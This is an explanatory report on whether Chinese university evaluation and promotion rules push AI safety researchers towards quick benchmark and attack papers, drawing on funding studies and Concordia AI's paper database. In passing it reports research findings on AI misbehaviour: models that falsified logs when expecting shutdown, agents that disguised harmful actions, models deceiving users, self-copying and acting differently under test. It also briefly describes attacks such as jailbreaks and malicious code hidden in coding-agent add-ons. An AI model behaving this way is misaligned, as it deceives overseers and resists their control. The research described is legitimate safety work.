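It also depends on reviewers recognising the better paper. If they judge the best paper by its conference, a Class A paper from a short project counts as much as one from a long project, so the short plan is again the better choice.

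### Evidence from other sciences

The best-known test of long-term funding comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder.

HHMI appointed most of its scientists for five years and typically renewed them at least once. It funded people rather than projects, so a scientist could drop an idea that wasn't working. Its first review was mild, and anyone it did not renew kept some funding for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

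The researchers started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They removed people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

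HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. These extra failures suggest that they took bigger risks, because merely picking the most talented people should not have led to more failures. The topics of their papers also changed more than the prize winners' did.

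These gains took four or five years to appear. For about the first three years, the HHMI scientists published at about the same rate as the other group. An academic on a six-year Chinese contract who took similar risks might have little to show until just before the final review.

HHMI also used a system similar to China's representative works. For renewal, its scientists submitted their five most notable papers from the past five years, although they had published 29 on average. But HHMI gave them secure funding and a lenient first review, which most Chinese universities that adopt representative works do not offer.

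One limit of the study is that HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. Its scientists also had more money, and per dollar they did not publish more than NIH grantees. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily extend the programme beyond a small elite, and Nintil, a blog about science and its institutions, calls the effect perhaps too good to be true. The results are good evidence that the programme as a whole changed what these scientists did, but we can't tell from them how much of the change came from the longer horizon.

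Longer grants may not be enough for people without secure jobs. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey experiment with hypothetical grants, found that larger and longer grants made academics care less about speed. On average, length had no clear effect on their willingness to take risks, but tenured professors responded more than untenured ones. If the same holds in China, a five-year grant would do little for a pre-tenure academic whose contract still ends in year six.

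By contrast, a 2022 study of European Research Council grants by Veugelers and colleagues, summarised in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), found that winning a grant was associated with riskier research among early-career scientists but not among senior ones. Perhaps a large and prestigious award makes a young scientist's career safer in a way that a longer grant alone does not. The study also found that the Council's reviewers were less likely to select risky proposals.

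*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 academics at American universities from five years before they won tenure to five years after. Their output rose steeply during the probationary years and typically peaked in the year before tenure. Afterwards, about two thirds took up at least one new topic, and their work became more novel by the standards of science as a whole. One would expect this pattern if up-or-out contracts make people postpone risky work.

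But the same academics produced fewer highly cited papers after tenure, and their most-cited paper tended to come before it. Deadlines may have pushed them to do their most influential work. Citations may also undervalue unusual research, at least for the first few years. The study covers people who succeeded, so it can't show what the pressure did to those who left.

The closest Chinese counterpart is *Shifting dual promotion pressures and research trade-offs among tenure-track STEM faculty* (Gao and Luo, 2026), which examined pre-tenure scientists and engineers at one leading university. Pressure to meet the university's minimum requirements dominated the first three years and pushed people towards winning national grants and away from papers and patents. Pressure to keep up with colleagues grew later and raised the number of indexed journal papers. Citation impact was highest under moderate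 pressure of either kind.

The study only partly supports the argument. Pressure led researchers to publish more papers, but mainly late in their contracts. Early on, it led them to pursue grants instead. Their work was also more influential under some pressure than under none. The study covers a single university and does not measure whether anyone chose easier problems, so it can't show whether the rules affect the choice between building a benchmark and developing a theory of how models form goals.

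Rules can also change a field even if no researcher responds to them. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates labs that never switch between safe and risky research in response to rewards. Labs that earn more credit produce more successors, who inherit their style. Every simulated community eventually does only safe or only risky research, and risky research takes over more often when its successes earn more credit. Something similar could happen in AI safety if groups that publish many benchmarks train most of the next generation of supervisors. The effect would be weaker than in the simulation, because people can change fields and copy groups other than their own.

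### Where the argument is weak

A paper's type is a poor guide to how long it took. Testing whether a model can do a month of skilled work could easily take longer than writing a short theory paper, because a team has to design the tasks, pay experts to attempt them and check the answers. Good benchmarks are also valuable because, without a shared test, nobody can tell which of two groups has the safer model. An evaluation system that favoured careful benchmarks would therefore help safety research.

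Attack papers are useful too. If researchers report a way around a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can fix the fault before someone uses it to cause harm. With too few of these papers, researchers would overestimate their defences. The worry about incentives therefore applies more narrowly, when a group publishes many variations on a known attack because the papers are quick to write, while nobody studies why the safeguards keep failing.

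High rejection rates are a more direct problem for the argument. A benchmark team will probably have a paper to submit, but the leading conferences reject about three quarters of submissions. Papers on popular topics may do worse, since a reviewer who has seen many similar tests will want a good reason for another. In the worked example, if crowding cuts a short project's chance of acceptance from 0.3 to below about 0.2, two long projects become more likely than the short ones to produce at least one paper. The real average acceptance rate is only a little above 0.2, so the advantage of quick work is less secure than it appeared from the original numbers.

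AI tools could also weaken the link between a paper's topic and how quickly it can be produced. ICLR's organisers say newcomers and established researchers feel pressure to use these tools to produce far more papers. They also refer to complaints from another conference about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", meaning poor AI-assisted papers on theory and interpretability. If a student can now produce a weak theory paper in a few weeks, counting papers will favour weak theory along with weak benchmarks. The tools would help much less with studies that have to wait for new models.

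ICLR notes that experienced authors can perhaps now finish an old kind of project in half the time, but says it most wants their "slow science". A tenured professor is free to respond to that request. A USTC student, however, still gets the same credit for an ambitious ICLR paper as for a routine one, since each counts as one top-tier output.

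## What do Chinese university groups publish on AI safety?

If degree and promotion rules push researchers towards quick projects, then an unusually large share of Chinese universities' AI safety papers should be about benchmarks, datasets or attacks. Nobody appears to have measured that share. The best available record counts papers by topic, and a paper's topic is only a loose guide to how long the project took.

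Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, tracks Chinese AI safety research in a database of technical papers that begins in April 2023. It has also published regular reports on the field since October 2023. The latest report has an interactive companion website and is dated 14 July 2026 in the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

### What the database includes

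The second report, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), explains which papers count. Chinese authors must have contributed substantially to the paper, and it must study a "frontier" model, which usually means a large general-purpose model and sometimes a model for scientific research. Both preprints and published papers qualify. The rules exclude most work on AI security, such as protecting a company's model from theft, but include research on attacks that make a large model misbehave and on the misuse of AI for hacking or weapons.

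The restriction to frontier models excludes studies of the internal calculations of small models, however general their findings, while benchmarks that score the latest chatbots qualify easily. Concordia AI gives this as one reason it found so little interpretability research. University groups can most easily afford to study small models, so the rule probably excludes a good deal of academic interpretability work. It might also exclude theorems about learning systems in general. The database may therefore make Chinese safety research look more tilted towards quick projects than it is.

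Including preprints helps because they show what a group worked on even if every conference rejected the paper. But slow projects that fail are still the most likely to be missed in any count of papers, since a student whose project failed after two years may have nothing to post.

The organisation also identifies "key" research groups. It uses the term "anchor authors" for the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually guided the work. In the 2024 report, a group was key if at least one member had been an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers. This was much stricter than the October 2023 standard, and the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 even though more groups were taking an interest in safety. Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua became one entry, and four joined.

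To judge the quality of these groups, Concordia AI checked whether their anchor authors had won or been nominated for best-paper awards at nine leading machine learning conferences, or appeared in a citation-based list of the top 2% of scientists in their field. Eight of the 11 groups had someone who met at least one of these tests, which suggests that established academics lead much of this research. They may be under less pressure to publish quickly than their students and junior colleagues. Concordia AI describes the measures as standard, but incomplete and slow to reflect recent work. It is an outside organisation with no promotions to decide, yet it used conference prizes and citations too.

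### How fast output has grown

The figures in the table come from several reports, and some of the periods overlap. The first and third rows are from the 2024 report. The second and fourth are from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), which reviews 2024. The last two are from the July 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

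| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to about October 2023 | 6 | Average |
| April to December 2023 | About 7 | Average |
| Half-year to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

At the end of 2024, Concordia AI thought that interest might have levelled off, because output had been steady all year. Output then roughly doubled, which can be checked against the size of the database. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a spring newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that the database held over 700 papers by November 2025. At the earlier averages, about 270 of these would date from before mid-December 2024. That leaves about 430 for the next eleven and a half months, or 37 a month, so June 2025 seems to have been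 a typical month.

The number of papers rose 58% between the two months, from 36 to 57 in April 2026, but this may overstate the growth in a full year's output. Groups tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines, and April falls just before the NeurIPS deadline, so it may not be a typical month. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because if papers appeared independently at an average of 36 a month, a month would rarely have more than 48.

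The field is still small. At 57 papers a month, Chinese groups would produce about 680 a year, less than 4% of the number submitted to ICLR alone in 2026. AI research as a whole has also been growing quickly, so these counts do not show that Chinese researchers are devoting a larger share of their effort to safety.

### Who writes the papers

The July 2026 report identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, had co-authored about one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. These figures do not give the universities' share of the papers, because some groups publish far more than others and many papers have authors from several institutions. For example, one January 2026 paper lists Zhejiang University, Sun Yat-sen University and Shanghai AI Lab, so it counts as both a university paper and a Shanghai AI Lab paper.

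The number of key groups had already risen from 11 in May 2024 to 24 that December. University labs accounted for most of the increase, and the number of company labs rose from two to five. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety a main focus. That is plausible, but the threshold is fixed at three papers, so groups can also qualify because the database covers more months.

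Between December 2024 and July 2026, monthly output tripled while the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28. Perhaps the established groups grew, or many new groups wrote one or two papers each. The organisation may also have raised the threshold for key groups again, as it did in 2024. The explanation matters for the argument about incentives because a large group that publishes 20 papers a year can give one student a slow project, while a group new to safety is more likely to start with something short.

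Few Chinese safety researchers work outside established institutions. In an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers have little philanthropic money and few full-time jobs available to them. No figures show how much independent groups receive. The nearest national estimate is that scientific research of all kinds received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023, with no separate figure for AI safety. If Corvino is right, a Chinese researcher who dislikes university evaluation can move to a company or a state lab, but has little chance of joining an independent research group.

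Safety can be a small part of AI research even at a leading university. In the first half of 2026, the research bulletin of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences had 32 pages on AI, of which three covered safety. Large models and robotics got 13 pages each, and AI theory got two. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that most colleagues who judge a safety researcher there will work on other topics.

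### Which topics they choose

The database groups papers by the problem they address, using categories adapted from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The examples below, from the 2024 report, show that these categories do not correspond to types of paper.

| Topic | What it covers | Example | Type of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making a system's aims and behaviour beneficial | Peking University: one model corrects the answers of a stronger one | Training method |
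| Robustness | Resisting attacks and other disturbances | Peking University and WeChat AI: hidden triggers in shopping agents | Attack |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as hacking, scientific misuse and fake images | Fudan University: marks that identify text written by a model | Safeguard |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting dangerous abilities | Tianjin University's OpenEval, which includes tests for power-seeking | Benchmark |
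| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Peking University: reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity | Interpretability |

Alignment was the most popular topic in the 2024 report, and alignment and robustness still dominated at the end of that year. Much of this work dealt with training models on human ratings of their answers, or with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Interpretability's share grew in 2024 but remained small. Researchers used it for practical purposes, such as finding the "neurons" or layers that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Concordia AI also noted new interest in unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and two studies on preventing people from retraining a model for malicious use.

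Interpretability's share of papers rose while the evaluation rules were in force, which is weak evidence against the claim that the rules leave room only for quick projects. The evidence is weak because an interpretability paper that locates a few safety neurons in an existing model can be fairly quick to produce, so the topic alone does not show that anyone took on a long, risky project.

Researchers also seem to follow new developments in AI. Issue 19 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025) featured papers on "superalignment", the problem of controlling systems much more capable than people. Issue 20 covered a paper that found greater vulnerability to jailbreaks in reasoning models that handle images. Issue 21 featured papers on deception, and issue 24 featured benchmarks of hacking ability. An editor chose these papers for the newsletter, so the selection could partly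 reflect its readers' interests.

Safety research on agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, has a longer record. In 2024, 17 papers in the database had "agent" in the title, about 8% of the year's total as estimated from the average monthly rate. By spring 2026, Concordia AI described a "flood" of publications on agent security.

Degree rules do not usually reward some kinds of this work. After the autonomous agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities and a government-backed institute disclosed a vulnerability in it and supplied a patch, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Tsinghua and the technology company Ant Group published a framework for keeping the agent secure at each stage of its use. A patch may protect more people than a paper about the vulnerability, but under most of the rules described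 earlier it would earn a student no credit unless it also led to a publication.

### How many are benchmarks, datasets or attacks?

The papers that Concordia has chosen to describe give a rough answer. The table below covers the 24 papers and projects in the 2024 report's account of notable research, most of them from the half-year before May 2024, and all 12 technical papers in the spring 2026 newsletter. Each paper is coded only by its main product, based on its title and Concordia's description, so a safeguard that comes with its own benchmark counts as a safeguard.

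| Main product | 2024 report | 2026 newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or other test | 4 | 3 |
| Dataset | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Training method, safeguard or repair | 9 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 1 |
| Position paper, other or unclear | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 12 |

Papers on benchmarks and attacks make up a third of each sample, with eight of 24 in the 2024 report and four of 12 in the 2026 sample. Some papers were hard to classify. Three more in the 2024 report could count as benchmarks, which would raise its total to 11. In the 2026 sample, the total could be anywhere from two to six, depending on how strictly the categories are applied.

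The 2026 papers show why the codes are debatable.

- Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and some falsified logs when they expected to be shut down. This counts as a test, though it could also count as a study of behaviour.
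- Fudan University's AutoControl Arena builds tests automatically. Ordinary program code runs the parts that must stay consistent, such as files and databases, and a language model writes the dialogue. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. It counts as a test, but its main product is a tool for making tests.
- Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG detects unsafe behaviour by agents and explains how it arose. It counts as a safeguard, although the lab released it with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions that people had checked.
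- SkillJect hides malicious code in add-ons for coding agents. It succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a simple attack, and is the only clear attack paper of the 12.

Fudan's tool could also matter for the incentive argument, because benchmark papers will take even less time to produce if researchers can generate reliable test environments automatically.

Neither sample is representative. Shanghai AI Lab appears on four of the newsletter's 12 papers, compared with about one in ten across the whole field, so the editors may favour well-known institutions or unusually strong work. They may also pass over routine benchmarks, the papers most relevant to the argument about incentives. The 2024 report gives examples of every topic, which spreads its papers more evenly across types than a random sample would. Even if the newsletter's 12 papers were a random sample,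 the true share of quick types could plausibly range from about 14% to 61%.

There is therefore no measure of whether Chinese safety research skews towards types of paper that are quick to produce. Such papers are common in the samples, but nothing there suggests that they crowd out everything else. Of the eight papers in the newsletter that list a university first, two are tests, five are safeguards or repairs, and none is an attack.

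The many papers on safeguards and repairs make paper type a less reliable measure of how quickly research can be done. Zhejiang University's *Safety at One Shot*, for instance, uses a single example to restore a model's safety after retraining. A student could run experiments of that kind on an open model in a few months, so such a project may fit a deadline as well as a benchmark project does. If the rules favour quick work, they could also favour quick safeguards and repairs, which a count of benchmarks, datasets and attacks would miss.

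Institutions outside universities also publish benchmarks. Concordia AI recorded over 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutes had published benchmarks or evaluations of frontier risks. Publication requirements for doctoral students cannot be the main reason for the institutes' work.

### From preprint to conference

Concordia's counts combine preprints with published papers, so they do not show how many papers reached a Class A venue. Three papers from the 2024 report, all posted in February 2024, reached Class A conferences that year. Peking University's interpretability paper on models' beliefs appeared at ICML in July. ToolSword, Fudan's benchmark of how safely models use tools, appeared at ACL in August, and a paper by Peking University and WeChat AI on attacking shopping agents appeared at NeurIPS in December. The interpretability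 paper was presented about five months after it was posted, so work of this kind can reach a leading conference soon after it is finished.

Three more recent papers, one of each type, show how differently a paper can stand with respect to the rules.

*DeceptionBench* (2025) is a benchmark by Huang, Sun and colleagues at Beihang and Tsinghua universities. Its 150 scenarios, in five areas including health care and education, test whether a model deceives people for its own benefit or to please them. The researchers varied the pressure on each model and found more deception when the situation rewarded it. They posted the paper in October 2025, after NeurIPS had accepted it, and the conference took place that December. Under USTC's rules, a student could have counted the paper from its acceptance, before most people could read it. A Peking University group had released a different test with the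 same name in May 2025.

*When Alignment Fails*, posted in November 2025 by Yan, Xie and colleagues in a project led from Westlake University, tests attacks on models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. The researchers altered the instructions, added patches or noise to the images, and created mismatches between the two. In simulated tasks, even small changes made the robot deviate from its intended behavior. Outside specialists assess Westlake's tenure cases, so a paper-count requirement is unlikely to be why the team wrote this paper.

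*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) is an interpretability paper on what causes moral indifference inside language models. Concordia AI lists it as work by Shanghai AI Lab from March 2026. Because the lab is not a university, its staff are not subject to university promotion rules, though students who work there may still have to meet their own university's degree requirements. Such an institute may find it easier to support interpretability research, but one paper is not enough evidence to establish this.

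For Concordia's purposes, all three papers counted as soon as they appeared online, well before some of them could have counted towards a degree. The dates don't show when each project began, so it is unclear from them whether the benchmark took less time than the interpretability study. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the groups or check records such as the first commits to their code.

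### Is China different?

Academics in other countries also publish benchmarks and attacks, face tenure reviews and compete for places at the same conferences. A third would be a high share for China only if universities elsewhere had a lower one. Concordia's database covers only Chinese papers, and other counts of safety research use different definitions, so comparing their totals with its 57 papers a month would be misleading.

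The closest comparison made under a single set of rules covers all AI research, not safety research specifically. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that, in an index of AI papers for the first quarter of 2026, research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. According to the index, universities and public institutes form the backbone of mainland AI research, whereas companies are more widely involved in the United States.

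This fits the idea that Chinese academics choose low-risk topics, and their evaluation rules may be one reason. But popular topics don't necessarily take less time to study. A group could spend five years on agent safety, one of the field's most popular topics, or write a short paper on a question nobody else has considered. The index also does not separate safety from other AI research, and safety researchers may choose their problems differently.

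A fair test would apply Concordia's inclusion rules to papers from American or European universities, then have people classify both sets by type without knowing where each paper came from. It would need to exclude companies and independent non-profit groups, which produce much of the safety research in the United States and whose staff do not need Class A papers to keep their jobs.

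## Do evaluation rules explain the pattern, and has the reform changed it?

Nobody seems to have run that test, so it is unclear whether Chinese universities publish an unusually large share of quick safety papers. If they do, evaluation rules are only one possible reason, and the researchers who could say how much the rules matter have said very little about it in public.

### What researchers have said

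In published interviews, essays and talks, in Chinese or English, no Chinese AI safety researcher or student appears to have said that a paper requirement made them take up or drop a research problem. Guan Qing, the Tongji professor who expected fixed targets to push people towards quick work, was talking about academics in general.

Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, gives the fullest account by a visitor. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes the professors who lead safety research there as conventional people who have risen through academia step by step. He says they value new ideas but try not to seem too weird, and that their work is less speculative than American safety research and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. One professor with many safety papers said that colleagues do not swap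 estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and asked whether Americans really do.

People in this setting seem likely to choose topics with little career risk. But Labenz admits not knowing "the ins and outs" of Chinese academic careers, and says that professors are much the same in both countries. The conversations were also anonymous, so nobody can check them against the rules of a particular university.

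In a 2023 forum post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, an anonymous writer who wanted to enter the field gave a different reason for its small size, the lack of paid careers. The writer guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, fewer than ten of them in technical alignment. The writer proposed paying researchers very well for open-ended work, possibly on interpretability, and letting them tell their friends. The estimate looks low if it was meant to include academics, since Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, mainly at universities, the following year. But a lack of jobs is a separate problem from paper counts, because a student could meet every publication requirement with safety papers and still not find a job in the field.

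People who have worked under both systems would be especially worth asking. Zhang Chi, for example, was a researcher at ByteDance from 2025 to 2026 and is now an assistant professor at Peking University. Che's interview with him in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* is mainly about life at the company.

The silence is only weak evidence that the rules have no effect. A student who depends on a supervisor's approval has little to gain from complaining in public. Many students may also never seriously consider a three-year problem, and so have no abandoned project to talk about. More testimony would not settle the question by itself, because someone whose project failed may find it easier to blame the rules than the idea.

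### Rival explanations

Five other explanations could account for many quick papers. They can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about who publishes such papers and what would change the pattern.

| Explanation | Who should publish the most quick work | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation rules | Students and pre-tenure academics at universities that count ranked papers | Less quick work after a university drops its list |
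| Limited computing power and model access | Groups with the fewest chips, whatever their rules | Few large training studies, but plenty of theory |
| State demand for tests | State institutes and companies as well as universities | Tests that follow official lists of risks |
| Roots in computer security | Groups in cybersecurity schools | Many attack papers, often at security conferences |
| Publication pressure in machine learning everywhere | University groups in every country | Little difference between Chinese and foreign universities |
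| Few independent nonprofits | No particular kind of university group | A difference between countries' totals, but not between their universities |

Computing power is a real constraint in China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes an AI sector that is building around this constraint, but it covers the whole sector rather than university labs. The constraint matters most for research on the internals of the largest models. Labenz puts the leading Chinese open models at about a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, these take 1,000 gigabytes, so a lab would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load such a model. By contrast, anyone can test the same model through an online service for a small fee.

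Limited computing power therefore gives a university group a good reason to write a benchmark or attack a leading model instead of studying its internals. It doesn't explain a shortage of theory or of interpretability work on small models, because both need little computing power. Although OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their models in mainland China, access is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Zhang told Che that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is ubiquitous at Chinese labs.

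The state, meanwhile, has created a large demand for tests. Before launching a generative AI service, a company must file the model with regulators and show in its application that the model passes content safety benchmarks on 31 listed risks, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also tests models. It published a research report on AI safety and security in November 2025 and has since launched a new round of evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

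State-backed researchers test for more extreme dangers too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025 and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models, with software from the British government's AI Security Institute. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to do more of this work themselves when they signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. But companies have been slow to publish results. Concordia AI reviewed ten major companies in 2026 and found that five had released a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every model.

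For benchmarks, this is the best supported of the rival explanations, because it also accounts for tests from institutes with no doctoral requirements. It explains some newer topics less well. The 31 risks in the filing rules concern content, so they give a university little reason to test whether a model will copy itself or deceive its users.

State demand and academic evaluation are also hard to separate in practice. *M3-SafetyBench*, by 杨, 程 and colleagues, presents a benchmark for Chinese-language models that covers harmful content and faulty behaviour, in general use and in education. Its lead authors are at Beijing Jiaotong University. The paper acknowledges funding from the national and Beijing science foundations, a research fund backed by Ant Group, and a programme for young talent run by the China Association for Science and Technology. A group like this could be responding to the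 government's need for tests, a company's interest, its members' wish for stronger academic records, or a gap in existing benchmarks. Evaluation rules can also directly reward work that meets state demand, since several universities count technical standards as student achievements.

Computer security is an older field in China than AI safety, and security researchers bring their own habits, such as treating a successful attack as a complete result. A national AI safety contest for undergraduates, hosted by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is meant to reform teaching in cybersecurity as well as AI, according to its 2026 guide. Security companies also pay for research. In 2024, the China Computer Federation (CCF) and the company NSFOCUS ran a fund for academics that covered AI security, data security, cloud security and methods of attack and defence. Under the fund's guide (CCF, 2024), each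 project was to last one year, receive at least 80,000 yuan (about 11,000 dollars) and help the company's products.

Applicants to that fund needed a doctorate and a senior academic rank, so even people who had already been promoted would have had to propose a project they could finish in a year. Short grants can keep projects short even after researchers no longer face an up-or-out contract, which makes it harder to attribute short projects to the contract alone.

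However, only five of the 36 papers in the two small samples counted earlier were attack papers. That does not look like a field dominated by security researchers, although Concordia AI leaves most security work out of its database, so its samples would miss many of these researchers.

Machine learning students outside China also face pressure to publish, since students everywhere compete for places at the same few conferences. If this competition explains most of the pattern, a doctoral student in Toronto should choose much the same projects as one at USTC in Hefei. The Chinese rules might still add to the pressure. An American student can show a future employer a good workshop paper or technical report, but a USTC student also has to satisfy a written formula to get the degree.

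### The missing nonprofits

Labenz considers the lack of independent nonprofits the deepest structural difference between Chinese and American safety research. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can pursue it for years if they persuade just one wealthy donor, and The Cognitive Revolution credits this arrangement with producing almost the whole Western field. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The grant would pay for about 3,000 of the smallest projects in the NSFOCUS scheme.

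As Labenz understands it, Chinese nonprofits need more official approval than American ones and mostly provide conventional services, so universities do much of the work that nonprofits do in America. Nick Corvino, whom the Carnegie Endowment lists as a visiting researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in the October 2026 ChinaTalk essay and argues that the rules on charities also favour established institutions. Companies that sell safety services are an alternative, but they need paying customers.

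Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. According to EconoTimes, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for any temporary project must be paid into the partner's bank account. Chinese individuals gave 33.9 billion yuan to charitable organisations in 2023, and companies gave more than three times as much, but there are no figures on whether any of it reached independent safety researchers.

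The government has not set up a research body to take the nonprofits' place. In February 2025 it backed the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. But the association is a network of existing institutions. When AI Frontiers examined it later that year, it had no staff or budget of its own and mainly represented China in international discussions.

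The shortage of nonprofits could make the two countries look different even if their universities behaved identically. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of university safety projects in both countries take less than a year, compared with 30% at nonprofits. If universities ran all the projects in one country, and universities and nonprofits each ran half in the other, 60% of projects in the first country would be short, compared with 45% in the second. Someone who saw only these totals might attribute the difference to the first country's promotion rules.

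The example is about project length because the effect on types of paper is less clear. Many of the best-known Western nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, specialise in testing models, so a Chinese nonprofit sector might publish more benchmarks, though perhaps ones that took longer to build.

Labenz and Corvino both show that Chinese researchers have few alternatives to universities, but neither compares the choices of people inside and outside them, so their accounts don't establish what researchers would do if they had more options. The lack of alternatives probably gives the evaluation rules more influence, since someone who wants to spend four years on a doubtful idea can't easily do it elsewhere.

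Together, the rival explanations account fairly well for the subjects of Chinese safety papers. Companies and regulators need tests, and prompting a large model takes fewer resources than studying its internals. Evaluation rules would have more influence on a project's size and where researchers submit the results than on its subject.

### Looking for a baseline from before 2020

The reform began in February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Concordia AI's database starts in April 2023, so every paper in it dates from after the reform. Nobody can therefore compare Chinese research on language model safety before and after the reform.

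Adversarial robustness, an older branch of safety research, might supply the missing comparison. Researchers in this field study inputs altered to fool a model, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels that makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign. Chinese groups were already working on such attacks and on defences against them, and in 2019 Tsinghua set up a centre for the theory of robust and explainable AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*. One could compare Chinese papers on the subject from 2016 to 2019 with those from 2021 to 2024 to see whether the mix of attacks, benchmarks, defences and proofs changed.

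A change in the pattern after the reform would not show that the reform caused it, because the field was also maturing and reviewers had come to expect more than a new attack. Comparing Chinese universities with foreign ones over the same years would remove trends that affected both. For example, if the share of attacks and benchmarks fell from 50% to 40% in China and from 45% to 38% elsewhere, the reform might explain the extra three percentage points of China's decline.

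Even that would be weak evidence about today's field. A student could often test an attack or a defence on small image classifiers within a few months, so the choice between them is a poor measure of willingness to take on slow work. Proofs that no small change can fool a model are probably the best indicator, since they are harder to plan, but Chinese universities may have produced too few of them before 2020 to support a firm conclusion.

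The reform may also have changed little because many computing faculties kept their lists of ranked venues, and USTC now requires more papers than it did in 2020. Where the requirements did not loosen, the reform was unlikely to change which problems researchers chose.

### Are the newer topics a sign of freedom?

Since late 2024, Chinese groups have published on subjects that seem far from the usual benchmarks of harmful content. The Cognitive Revolution lists a December 2024 paper on whether AI systems can copy themselves, a May 2025 paper on models that behave differently when they notice a test, and *SafeSeek*, a March 2026 paper on locating the parts of a language model responsible for safe behaviour. One might expect papers like these if the reform had given academics more freedom.

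But researchers can take up new subjects because they have become prominent, without any change in the rules. Labenz finds close Western counterparts for nearly all of these papers and heard speakers in Beijing cite METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research as inspirations. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that younger Chinese researchers in particular follow the international debate on X. Western ideas also reach a broader audience. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI risks in January 2026, an influential technology account on WeChat summarised it for Chinese readers the next day.

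Working on a question that others have shown to be answerable is also less risky than finding a new one. A student can borrow the earlier design, change the models or the language, and expect a publishable result. Such borrowing would be evidence against freer choice, although similar papers do not always mean copying. Labenz saw a talk in Shanghai on switching off the dangerous parts of a model. The work closely resembled recent work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, but Labenz thinks the Chinese team had the idea independently.

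Official attention is another possible cause. Labenz suggests that Chinese universities took up safety faster than American ones because national leaders signalled that it mattered. The Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision in 2024, early enough to have influenced the papers above. Xi Jinping's remarks on the loss of control over AI, at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, came too late to have inspired them. The rapid improvement of the models could also explain the papers, because it made self-copying worth testing.

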